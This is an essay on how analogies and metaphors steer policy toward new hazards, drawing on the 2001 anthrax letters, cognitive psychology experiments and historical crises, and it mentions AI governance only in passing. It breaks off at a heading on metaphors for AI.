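# How early analogies steered responses to new hazards, and what this implies for AI

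## What an analogy is and how it enters policy

To draw an analogy is to compare two things and use what you know about one to reach a conclusion about the other. Officials and their scientific advisers use analogies when a new hazard appears, such as an unfamiliar infection or a powerful new technology, because they know little about it and much more about older hazards. The older case then shapes their first estimates of the danger, their first controls and sometimes the law that follows.

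The American anthrax letters of 2001 are a small and well-documented example. In September and October, someone mailed at least four letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. The first illnesses appeared in Florida and New York, almost all among media company employees. No postal worker in either place fell ill. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, concluded that postal workers elsewhere were not at risk either, reasoning that the same conditions would probably apply to later letters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reviewed what followed in *U.S. Postal Service* (2004). A letter to Senator Tom Daschle passed through the Brentwood mail centre in Washington on about 12 October. Staff opened it on 15 October, and the Senate office building closed the next day. Brentwood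 stayed open until 21 October, when CDC confirmed that a worker there had inhalation anthrax, the form that often kills. GAO told Congress in 2003 that two other Brentwood workers died, one that day and one the next.

Besides the comparison with Florida and New York, CDC officials reasoned that taped envelopes would hold the powder in, and that few spores would float free because anthrax spores clump together in nature. The second reason also relied on a comparison, between a manufactured powder and the anthrax found in soil and animal hides. When GAO called all this "assumptions", CDC objected and described its advice as inference from past experience and from what it had observed in Florida and New York, which is a fair description of reasoning by analogy.

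### The parts of an analogy

In an analogy, people draw conclusions from a familiar case, the source case, and apply them to a new hazard, the target case. For CDC, the source case was the Florida and New York letters, and the target case was the letter to Daschle.

The source had features P and Q, and the target has P, so we infer that the target will also have Q. At Brentwood, P was a sealed letter of anthrax spores going through the mail, and Q was postal workers staying healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) classes such arguments as inductive, which means that the premises support the conclusion, anywhere from very weakly to nearly conclusively, but don't guarantee it.

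How strongly an analogy supports a conclusion depends on what the two cases share. A surface likeness is a shared appearance, name, place or symptom that need not affect how the hazard behaves. A structural likeness is a shared pattern of causes, such as the same route of spread or the same bottleneck in supply. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy by structure alone, meaning that the same system of relations holds in both cases, whether or not the things in them look alike. People reason about electric current as if it were flowing water, though a wire looks nothing like a river. Surface likeness has more to do with which old case comes to mind. According to Gentner, once people have matched up two cases, they fill gaps in the new case with whatever holds the matching place in the old one. They can therefore carry over a belief without deciding to.

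The key likeness is the similarity on which the policy conclusion depends. At Brentwood it was the sealed envelope, since nobody would have called the workers safe if the letters had travelled open. The logician George Joyce, whom Norton quotes in *The Material Theory of Induction*, held in 1936 that an analogy has value only if the shared feature is causally connected with the inferred one. Sealing an envelope passes that test because it keeps most powders in. Norton replies that a causal connection is not enough, since living underwater is causally connected with having gills, yet whales have none. A critical difference is one between source and target that prevents the conclusion from following from the key likeness. In the Daschle letter it was the fineness of the powder, because some of its particles were about a micron across, smaller than the pores in the envelope's paper.

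Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set out in 1966 a way to lay such comparisons side by side. In her simplest example, which *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces, someone wonders whether there are humans on the Moon. Known similarities, such as the spherical shape of both Earth and the Moon, make up the positive analogy. Known differences make up the negative analogy, which here is that Earth has an atmosphere and the Moon has none. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has confirmed or ruled out in the target, such as the presence of humans. The conclusion always starts out as one of these unconfirmed features. In this example the one known difference is enough to defeat the argument, since humans need air.

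The same exercise for the anthrax letters, using what CDC knew on 18 October 2001 and taking New York as the source, looks like this:

| Feature | New York letters | Daschle letter | Hesse's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax spores in a taped envelope | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Passed through high-speed sorting machines | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Addressee | News media | Senator | Negative |
| Powder coarse enough to stay out of the air | Apparently, since no postal worker fell ill | Unknown | Neutral |
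| Postal workers stay healthy | Yes | Unknown | Neutral (the conclusion) |

CDC later testified that it had at first assumed the anthrax in all the letters was alike. In Hesse's terms, it had reclassified the fourth row from neutral to positive without a measurement, and the conclusion in the fifth row depended on that change. Hesse set conditions that a sound analogical argument must meet, and philosophers have been amending them since.

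A rival analogy is another plausible source case that recommends a different policy. A suspected leak from a Soviet bioweapons facility in 1979 offered one. By published accounts, it caused 79 cases of inhalation anthrax and 68 deaths. Anyone who had started from that case would have worried about airborne powder first and skin contact second.

### Metaphors and policy templates

Bartha distinguishes analogies in the strict sense, which spell out the similarities they rely on, from metaphors, which convey them in an evocative and open-ended way. Politicians who call AI development a "race" have not specified how it resembles one. The word can still influence how people think about AI. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) argues that such metaphors emphasize competition over cooperation.

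In *AI is Like…*, a review for the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2023) treats "analogy" and "metaphor" as nearly interchangeable because people seem to process both in similar ways. He reserves the term "foundational metaphor" for a comparison so deeply built into policy that people may stop noticing it is a comparison. His clearest example is "cyberspace". For over a decade, the US military framed the internet as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas argues that this framing widened the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

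A policy template is a plan, regulator or treaty form built for the source case and reused for the target. An analogy gives a reason to believe something about the target, while a template gives policymakers something to copy, and either can be used without the other. The Postal Service had a template for anthrax in 2001. Two years earlier, after a growing number of suspicious incidents, some of them spills of white powder, it had issued guidance telling managers to isolate a suspect item and evacuate the building. The guidance covered letters and spills that somebody had noticed. Nobody noticed any powder at the Brentwood mail facility, so managers judged that the guidance did not apply.

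Writing on AI often uses analogies without treating them as templates. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them use the nuclear case as something other than a model to copy. Some borrow the vocabulary of deterrence. Others study failures, such as the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected. Hatz concludes that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons miss much of what the comparison is for. That seems right for deterrence theory and cautionary tales, but it doesn't defend proposals to copy a nuclear agency for AI. Hatz grants that transferring a policy directly requires the two cases to be much more similar.

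### What an analogy can supply

Four things can pass from a source case into policy, and the Brentwood decision contained all of them.

Most obviously, an analogy supplies assumed values for how deadly the hazard is, how fast it spreads and how far people can control it. CDC assumed that it takes thousands of spores to cause inhalation anthrax and that a taped envelope would not release that many. On 15 October New Jersey's state epidemiologist told workers at the Trenton mail centre that the chance of catching anthrax from an unopened envelope was "infinitesimal". Three days later CDC confirmed the first case in a New Jersey letter carrier.

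Assumed values also matter in ordinary epidemics. The serial interval is the time between one patient's first symptoms and those of the person they infect, and health officials use it to estimate how long they have to trace contacts. *Serial interval and incubation period of COVID-19*, a pooled analysis of published studies, gives a mean of 5.2 days for Covid-19, shorter than for the related coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS. A planner who borrowed the SARS figure would have overestimated the time available. Early estimates from Covid-19 itself were also imperfect. According to *Early reports of epidemiological parameters of the COVID-19 pandemic*, they fell from 7.5 days in late January 2020 to between 4 and 5 by early March.

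The source case also suggests what kind of control to use. Because CDC expected skin anthrax at worst, which doctors can readily treat, it recommended gloves and saw no need to close buildings. In AI policy, the comparison with nuclear materials suggests controlling physical inputs, and several of the works Hatz reviewed propose governing advanced chips much as states govern uranium.

An analogy can also enter policy through the choice of who takes charge. The Postal Service treated the letters as a public health matter and deferred to public health agencies, whose experts drew on their experience with natural outbreaks. Early cases in a natural outbreak are usually a reliable guide to how the disease is spreading, but an attacker can change the method from one letter to the next. CDC told GAO afterwards that it had not properly understood this difference. At the Capitol, the Attending Physician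 made the decision, and the response was faster. GAO attributes the contrast partly to who was in charge and partly to the visible powder in Daschle's office.

Finally, an analogy can determine who bears the burden of proof. Brentwood stayed open until a confirmed illness proved the danger, and postal managers told GAO that closing it without a recommendation from health or law enforcement authorities would have been irresponsible. Nuclear safety regulation instead requires operators to show that they keep certain risks below a set threshold, and Hatz reports proposals to require the same of AI developers.

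These four things can come from more than one source. The European Union's AI Act borrows from at least three, according to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026). It treats AI systems as products that must pass a conformity assessment, as infrastructure with obligations that vary by area of use, and as intermediaries that owe the public certain disclosures. According to the paper, these frames are incompatible and the result is unstable. It is equally possible that a technology with many uses needs several kinds of duty, and the mixture alone does not show which view is correct.

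### Where comparisons enter the policy process

At Brentwood, the comparison was introduced when the decision was being made, and it caused harm within days. The process is slower with technologies, and Maas distinguishes five stages at which a comparison can affect it.

The earliest stage an analogy can influence is innovation itself. Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the analogy between minds and machines, and the view that computers were only tools came to dominate Soviet science. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The second stage is the study of a technology's effects, where an analogy helps determine which disciplines are involved. Likening software code to legal text, for instance, drew in legal scholars. The third stage is the regulatory agenda. Campaigners who emphasised the injuries that blinding lasers and landmines inflict helped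 to get both banned, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".

At the fourth stage, policymaking, the analogy draws attention to some problems and remedies and away from others. Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms influenced the early debates on nanotechnology. Calling an AI system a "product" makes product safety law seem the obvious way to regulate it, though such law does not cover risks that arise during development and is poorly suited to harms to fundamental rights. The fifth stage is legislation and the courts. In the mid-2000s, American judges ruling on censorship tended to treat search engines like newspaper editorials. In recent copyright suits over image generators, plaintiffs have called the models collage tools, and some on the other side have likened them to an art inspector who takes measurements but copies nothing.

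Maas gathered most of these cases from other scholars as illustrations. They show that a comparison was present at each stage. It is harder to tell whether the outcomes would have been different without it, and several of them, especially that of the landmine campaign, had plenty of other causes.

### Why new hazards invite analogy

Officials have to make decisions about a new hazard before they have direct evidence about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Before October 2001, the United States had not recorded a case of inhalation anthrax for 25 years, so CDC had to reason from indirect evidence in the six days between the opening of the Daschle letter and the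 first confirmed case at Brentwood.

Some advisers defend the use of analogies outright. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evidence-based policy need not wait for observed harms, and it counts comparison with historical cases among the proper tools, alongside modelling and simulation. It makes a point about transparency using the example of tobacco and oil companies that misrepresented critical data while policy was still being decided, but says it does not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. Courts and treaty bodies also have a more practical reason to use analogies, since extending an existing rule to a new case is usually easier than renegotiating the agreement behind it.

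An analogy that stands in for missing evidence becomes a problem when people keep relying on it after evidence is available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a misleading analogy can become entrenched because people go on to gather data that conform to it. One safeguard is a revision trigger, an observation named in advance that would lead decision-makers to drop or change the analogy. A back-test helps judge afterwards whether they should have seen the problem, by applying a test to a past case using only what was known at the time. A back-test of the Brentwood decision could use the Soviet leak and the fact that the sorting machines' rollers squeezed some 37,000 letters an hour, but not the size of the pores in the envelopes, which the FBI established only on 23 October.

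A positive sample from the building would have been a natural trigger for revising the analogy. CDC, reasoning from its earlier investigations, had concluded that testing was unnecessary, but the Postal Service arranged tests anyway. Two quick tests on 18 October came back negative, and the positive results from other samples taken that day arrived on 22 October, the day after Brentwood closed.

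## How policymakers come to choose an analogy

CDC officials had a source case at hand in October 2001 because they had just investigated the Florida and New York letters. The Soviet leak was 22 years old and had nothing to do with the mail. Officials often choose analogies in a similar way. Something about the new hazard reminds them of an old one, they fit the old case to the new facts, other candidates drop out of the discussion, and the choice ends up in plans and budgets. Psychologists have studied the first two steps closely in the laboratory, mostly with students. Evidence on the last two comes mainly from case studies of governments.

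### What brings an old case to mind

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) tested whether people would use a story they had just learned to solve a problem with a similar structure. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on the roads, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. In the problem, a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they add up only at the tumour.

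In one experiment, students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a test of recall, and then tried the tumour problem. When the experimenters mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students found the solution. Without that hint only 3 of 15 did, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that just one of the three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so the difficulty was in thinking to use it. In another experiment, which left out the irrelevant stories, 43% of the students given the general's story solved the problem before any hint, and 76% had solved it after one. The researchers caution that the samples were small and that they tested only one problem.

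*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) examines what people think of when they miss the useful case. Students read 32 short stories. A week later they read 20 new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. In one original, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses, she gives him some feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. One new version kept the plot and changed the characters, so that a country under attack sells computers to its attacker, which then promises not to attack again. Another kept similar characters and changed the plot, so that an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise, and he later shoots her with an arrow that carries them.

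A separate group of students rated how sound each match was, meaning how well they could predict one story from the other. The results of this experiment, the second of four, were:

| What the new story shared with the original | Students recalled the original | Soundness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar characters and the same plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Similar characters only | 53% | 2.70 |
| The same plot only | 12% | 4.16 |
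| Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

All four versions also shared individual events with the original, such as an attack or a gift. Similar characters made students far more likely to recall a story, while a shared plot made almost no difference. Soundness depended instead on the shared plot, with similar characters making almost no difference. Across all 80 pairs of stories, recall and soundness were virtually uncorrelated (0.008).

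The gap varies between experiments. In the first, with 30 MIT students, a shared plot raised recall from 25% to 44%, while similar characters raised it to 78%. Gentner and colleagues also report that Holyoak and Koh, using variants of the tumour problem, found that surface and structural likeness had about equal effects on what people thought of unprompted. So structural likeness can bring a case to mind, but it seems to be the less reliable cue.

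### When people supply their own analogies

Ministers have to find their own analogies rather than draw on a set of stories given to them. Blanchette and Dunbar (1998), in *Constraints on the production and evaluation of analogies*, asked people to imagine they were consultants to a campaign for or against eliminating a government's budget deficit, and gave them 20 minutes to come up with analogies. The participants produced 262. The researchers rated surface similarity as high if an analogy involved money or came from politics or economics, as with family budgets and mortgages, and 71 analogies (27%) did. The other 191 (73%) came from quite different subjects but shared the structure of the deficit problem.

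Taking this as evidence about memory has two problems: people may have made up an analogy to fit the task instead of remembering a case, and they may know many more distant cases than close ones. Trench and Minervino (2014), in *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval*, designed their experiments to control for both. In one experiment, described by Gentner, the possible source cases were popular films that participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to make a persuasive argument about a situation with the same structure as a scene in the film. 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not.

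Simple arithmetic shows how both findings can be true. Suppose someone knows 10 relevant cases from the problem's own field and 60 from elsewhere (both numbers are invented). If each close case has a 70% chance of coming to mind and each distant one 30%, this person will think of 7 close cases and 18 distant ones. Distant cases then make up 72% of the list, about what Blanchette and Dunbar found, even though each close case was more than twice as likely to come to mind.

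Critics of the laboratory work had also objected that people read inconsequential stories without much thought, and that the supposedly superficial matches may have shared some structure by accident. Minervino and Trench (2024) addressed these objections in *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval* and still found that people retrieved surface matches more readily than distant analogs.

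The task also affects which analogies people find. Blanchette and Dunbar's participants were searching deliberately and had time to produce a long list, and Gick and Holyoak's students did much better when told to search. An official who takes the first case that comes to mind is closer to the students who got no hint. Expertise should help, since Gentner reports that people get better at retrieving purely structural matches as they learn a field. But a new hazard may fall outside everyone's field, or its closest structural match may be in a field the official doesn't know.

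Surface likeness is a decent shortcut for familiar kinds of problem. Gentner points out that surface and structure tend to go together in ordinary life. Most things that look like dogs behave like dogs. The shortcut misleads policymakers when a hazard looks like one thing and behaves like another.

### Fitting the old case to the new one

Once a case comes to mind, people have to work out which parts of it correspond to which parts of the new one. Gentner (1983) proposed rules for this step in *Structure-Mapping*, using the comparison between an atom and the solar system as an example. Gentner distinguished attributes, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve.

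To interpret the analogy, people first match the nucleus to the sun and the electron to a planet. They then drop the objects' attributes, such as the sun's yellow color, and try to keep the relations between them. They don't keep every relation. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but people carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner explains this with the systematicity principle, which holds that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The gravitational force between the sun and a planet increases with their masses and decreases with the distance between them. Each body's acceleration is this force divided by its own mass, so the lighter body moves more. The difference in mass is therefore part of a system that also includes distance, force and motion, while the difference in temperature is not.

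The rules explain how people interpret a comparison, but an interpretation can be coherent and still false. CDC's reasoning about the taped envelopes was a coherent causal chain, the kind that systematicity would lead people to carry over whole, including the untested assumption about the powder.

Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard developed a rival account in which three things influence how people match two cases: similarity between the individual parts, consistent structure, and purpose, meaning what the person wants from the comparison. People settle on the match that best satisfies all three overall. Gentner's theory also includes purpose, but mainly after the matching, when someone judges whether the resulting inferences are relevant to a goal. Holyoak had earlier even defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal".

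This disagreement matters for policy because a biased analogy may not prove bad faith. If purpose affects the matching itself, an official who already wants to act may honestly see the parallels that favour action and overlook the rest.

### How rivals drop out

A rival analogy may never come to mind, so nobody compares it with the favourite. Forbus, Gentner and Law built a computer model of memory called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". It quickly and crudely compares the new case with everything in memory, then checks the structure of the few cases that pass. If human memory works like this, carefully asking which precedent fits best helps only if the right one passed the first comparison.

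A good analogy can also crowd out other ideas. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments on the tumour problem, students who read no story offered an average of 2.12 proposals besides the converging rays, while those who read about the attack on the fortress offered 1.17. About 28% of the students without the story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who read it.

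Bad solutions transfer as well. When Gick and Holyoak asked students to solve the general's problem themselves, 24 suggested sending groups of soldiers one after another down a single road. Ten of these then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. This does not work, because it spares the tumour as much as the healthy tissue. The instructions asked for every idea, even ones the students would reject, so we can't tell how many thought it would work.

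### Recent, vivid and personal cases

Governments do use history. Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, called historical reasoning "the dominant mental methodology of real policymakers" (quoted in The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, 2025). The historian Ernest May argued in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that American foreign policymakers tend to seize on the first precedent that comes to mind and look little further. This is roughly what one would expect from the experiments.

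The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong brought the two kinds of research together in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. Khong concluded that the Korean War was the most influential comparison, and that policymakers thought of it partly because the two wars looked similar on the surface. In both, a communist north threatened a non-communist south in a divided Asian country. Personal experience also mattered. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been in charge of East Asian affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began. George Ball, the leading dissenter, had advised the French as a lawyer during their war in Indochina and preferred their defeat there as a precedent.

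Even people who agree on the source case can disagree about what to take from it. The Rockefeller Foundation, in an essay on AI metaphors, describes the 1965 debate over Vietnam as one between people who cited Munich to argue for escalation and people who cited Korea as a quagmire to avoid. In Khong's account, the Korean analogy mainly supported intervention, because American troops had saved South Korea. When a memo cites Korea, we can therefore infer little about the policy its author wanted until we know which part of the war the author had in mind.

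A vivid enough case can dominate policymakers' thinking even if it is neither recent nor personal. *Governing by Looking Back* (Brändström, Bynander and 't Hart, 2004) examines the European Union's sanctions against Austria. In October 1999 the Freedom Party, which many people considered far right, did well in Austria's elections and then entered coalition talks. Over one weekend in January 2000, the other 14 member states agreed to threaten Austria with diplomatic isolation if the party joined the government. Politicians kept comparing its leader, Jörg Haider, with Hitler. Shimon Peres, a former Israeli prime minister, noted that both men were gaining power by democratic means, but he also pointed to a superficial likeness, that Hitler too came from Austria.

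The comparison was more vivid because key leaders were attending a Holocaust conference in Stockholm as the issue arose. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, said that a speech there had persuaded him to push harder for sanctions. A much closer precedent was available. In 1986, after it emerged that Kurt Waldheim had lied about his service in the German army, foreign governments threatened to cut diplomatic contacts if Austrians elected him president. He won with 54% of the vote. Brändström and colleagues found no evidence that anyone considered this failure in 2000. The new threat also failed to stop the coalition, which took office in February, and the 14 governments dropped the sanctions seven months later.

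The Hitler comparison shaped how the leaders saw the stakes, but it could not help them judge whether sanctions would work. Nobody had stood firm against Hitler before the war, so the leaders had no earlier result from which to predict the effect of sanctions.

### Plans that organisations already hold

Sometimes the analogy comes with an organisation's existing procedures. In October 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground near the Swedish naval base at Karlskrona. Sweden detained it, allowed the world's press to cover the story, and came out of the affair well. A year later the navy believed it had trapped another submarine in Hårsfjärden, a bay near Stockholm. The government had a detention order ready. Defence staff had been scouting the coast for places to put a press centre, and only days earlier the navy had practised capturing a submarine in a secret exercise.

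Most of this preparation concerned what to do with a submarine once Sweden had one. That had been the entire problem in 1981, when the submarine was stuck on the rocks. In 1982 the navy first had to force one to the surface, which might take enough explosive to sink it and kill the crew. No submarine ever surfaced, and the authorities eventually admitted that they had never positively identified one. "We thought it was like in Karlskrona, but it was the direct opposite," recalled Admiral Stefenson, then chief of staff of the armed forces.

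The better precedent was a hunt in 1980, when the navy had used explosives against a suspected submarine and had also come away with nothing. The navy had set up a permanent unit of analysts in response. But the plans for detention and publicity came from 1981 and assumed that Sweden would have a submarine to detain. Once officials have written orders and trained staff around a comparison, they can act on it without making the comparison again. Governments with pandemic plans written for influenza were in a similar position in 2020.

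Brändström and colleagues suggest five things that make policymakers more likely to use a case: how recent it is, how closely it resembles the present one, how many of them lived through it, how strong its psychological impact was, and how well it suits their organisation's procedures or interests. In a rough check against their two crises, only psychological impact predicts the chosen analogy in both. Swedish policymakers chose the 1981 submarine over the older 1980 hunt, but European leaders responding to Austria chose Hitler over the far more recent Waldheim affair. In both crises the neglected case was arguably the closer match. Personal experience doesn't explain the choices either, since many of the Swedish decision-makers had lived through both earlier submarine incidents and none of the European leaders had been in office during the Waldheim affair. Existing procedures can explain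 the choice in the Swedish crisis but hardly in the Austrian one, where governments had to improvise.

That is weak evidence, since the researchers chose these two crises because an analogy had been prominent in them. David Houghton's study of the Iran hostage crisis found many competing analogies, so a single one does not always dominate.

### Choosing an analogy to suit the policy

Policymakers may also decide first and look for a precedent afterwards. Opponents of concessions to dictators regularly cite Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938. The Strategist describes them doing so again in 2025, when President Trump proposed that Ukraine give up territory for peace. Some of them presumably oppose concessions because of Munich, while others would oppose them anyway and cite Munich because they find it persuasive. Their speeches would sound the same, and both groups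 might be right about Ukraine.

The sponsors of the sanctions against Austria approached the other leaders one at a time, demanded immediate answers and gave each the impression that the rest had already agreed. Because the sponsors compared Haider to Hitler, a leader who hesitated risked looking soft on Haider. Yet Brändström and colleagues also think that some of the sponsors sincerely believed the comparison, and that an analogy can serve both thought and persuasion. Holyoak and Thagard's account supports this view, since it holds that wanting a policy can affect which parallels a person notices.

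### What each route would leave in the record

Historians cannot observe an official being reminded of a past event, but they can look for evidence that it happened. Khong compares what officials say in public with what they say in private. An analogy that appears only in speeches may be meant to persuade, while one that also appears in diaries and closed meetings has probably affected how officials think. Brändström and colleagues add more specific signs. The table combines these with the order of events, which is often the best clue.

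| Route | Signs that support it | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| A recent or vivid case came to mind | The comparison appears in the first conversations or private notes, within statements about causes | Staff papers weigh several precedents before officials settle on one |
| The organisation had a plan | Old procedures reappear in new orders, sometimes with no stated comparison | Officials write new procedures or soon abandon the old ones |
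| The analogy suited a policy | Officials back the policy before they mention the comparison, and use it only with receptive audiences | The comparison appears in private before anyone favours the policy |

The Swedish records fit the second row well, because the detention order and the press arrangements existed before the crisis began. The Austrian case is harder to place. The governments produced no formal reports on the situation and no review of how earlier sanctions had worked. That is consistent with leaders acting on whatever came to mind, but fast and informal decisions produce few written records in any case.

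A rival analogy that nobody raised is the hardest thing to document. Brändström and colleagues look for its "conspicuous absence" from the deliberations, and admit that this requires the analyst to know the alternatives. With hindsight, one can nearly always find an old case that would have been a better guide. A fair back-test should therefore count only rivals that officials had some reason to consider. Waldheim's election easily qualifies because it had been international news less than 14 years earlier and had involved the same country and much the same threat.

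## How far an analogy changes the decision

An official who cites a precedent may have decided because of it, or may be using it to defend a choice made for other reasons. Experimenters can separate these possibilities by giving similar groups the same problem with different comparisons. If the groups recommend different things, the comparison caused the difference. Historians see each decision only once, so they need other methods.

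### Munich, Vietnam and the Gulf

Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked 42 political science undergraduates how to resolve a hypothetical international crisis. Details that recalled Munich or Vietnam but had no bearing on the crisis influenced what the students recommended. Surface likeness can therefore affect people's advice as well as what they remember. In two further studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college coaches rated invented American football players more highly when the descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. Judging players is part of a coach's job, so experience doesn't seem to give full protection. Because the samples were small, they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be elsewhere.

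Ten years later, the same two precedents came up in a real crisis. Before the 1991 Gulf War, supporters of force compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents warned of another Vietnam. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) thought it no great exaggeration to say that "the United States went to war over an analogy".

Their experiments tested the narrower question of how people extend an analogy they have been given. In the two days after the war began, they asked students in Los Angeles to suppose that Hussein was Hitler and say who the other participants were. Of the 122 who tried, 42 knew enough about the Second World War to give usable answers. Twenty-one matched President Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with the United States of the Second World War. Thirteen matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight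 mixed the two patterns.

In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the war, all accurate but with different emphases. Among those who gave one of the two consistent answers, 11 students who had read a history centred on Roosevelt and American supplies chose the match with Roosevelt's America, and 1 chose Churchill's Britain. Among those who had read a history centred on Churchill and the British, 2 chose Roosevelt's America and 11 chose Churchill's Britain.

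This could matter for policy, because Britain went to war when Germany invaded Poland, while the United States stayed out until Japan attacked it. Two people who accept that Hussein is Hitler can still disagree about what America should do. But neither mapping task included a question about whether the students supported the war. The results show how people fill in an analogy once they accept it, but they don't show that the analogy made anyone choose war.

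### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, measured policy preferences. They gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was a "virus infecting" it. A later verb matched the metaphor ("lurking in" or "plaguing"), and the crime statistics were identical. The researchers then asked what Addison should do, and sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or jails, and social reform, such as better schools. They then varied the design in four online experiments.

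| What participants read and did | Usable answers | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two metaphorical phrases; proposed a solution | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| One metaphorical word at the start; proposed a solution | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Gave a synonym for the word, then read a report without it; proposed a solution | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| One word at the start; chose an issue to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
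| One word at the end; chose an issue to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor affects how people interpret what they read after it, since the same word had no effect at the end of the report. If they are right, a comparison in the first line of a briefing matters more than one in the last. Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them. In the first experiment, only 15 cited it, and most of the others cited the statistics. The researchers reported that, where the metaphor had an effect, it shifted opinion by 18 to 22 percentage points, compared with a gap of 8 points between Republicans and everyone else.

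Those numbers made the study famous, but Maas notes in his review for the Institute for Law & AI that even in the first experiment, most people in both groups favoured enforcement. So a majority vote in either group would have produced the same policy.

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found the effect again when people chose from a list of solutions. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) then pointed out that nobody had compared the two metaphors with neutral wording or asked people for their views beforehand. The study added a version that called crime a "problem", and versions without the other metaphors in the text, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", which might have been reinforcing the metaphor for crime.

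Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. Participants ranked five measures, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement measures. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Two of the experiments also asked for preferences before participants read the report of a crime wave. Reading it raised the average from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans, whichever word the report used.

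### The reply, and what remains of the effect

The dispute then centred on one of the five measures, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, asked 242 people to rate each measure from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). Neighbourhood watch scored 37, down from 59 in an earlier survey of 35 people, while the ratings of the other four had barely changed.

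They combined their own new experiment with part of Steen and colleagues' largest one, for a total of 876 people, and looked only at first choices. When neighbourhood watch was counted as enforcement, 54% of "beast" readers and 61% of "virus" readers chose enforcement, the opposite of the original finding. When it was counted as reform, the figures were 34% and 30%, which is the original pattern but much weaker. The new ratings are a reasonable ground for reclassifying neighbourhood watch, but the effect is not robust, because its direction depends on how that one ambiguous answer is classified.

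A further experiment avoided the problem by offering only two choices, more street patrols or better education. Of 521 participants, 61% of "beast" readers and 53% of "virus" readers preferred patrols. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a statistically significant effect (p = 0.039), but they tested whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. A rough calculation from the published percentages, comparing the two groups directly, gives a p-value of about 0.08. This means a gap this large would appear about 8% of the time if the metaphor made no difference. Political party now mattered far more than the metaphor, with 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats choosing patrols.

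*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) found a similarly fragile effect. In answers from 115 people, support for enforcement was again higher after "beast", but the difference was statistically significant only when the analysis left out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally.

A single metaphor probably has a small effect on policy preferences, perhaps a few percentage points, and in some settings none. The meta-analysis *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled experiments on political topics and found that metaphors are, on average, slightly more persuasive than literal wording, though results vary a good deal between studies.

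Experiments may understate the effect of the metaphors that politicians use. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors in analyses of political texts were typically more negative and more extreme than those in experiments.

### Metaphors for AI

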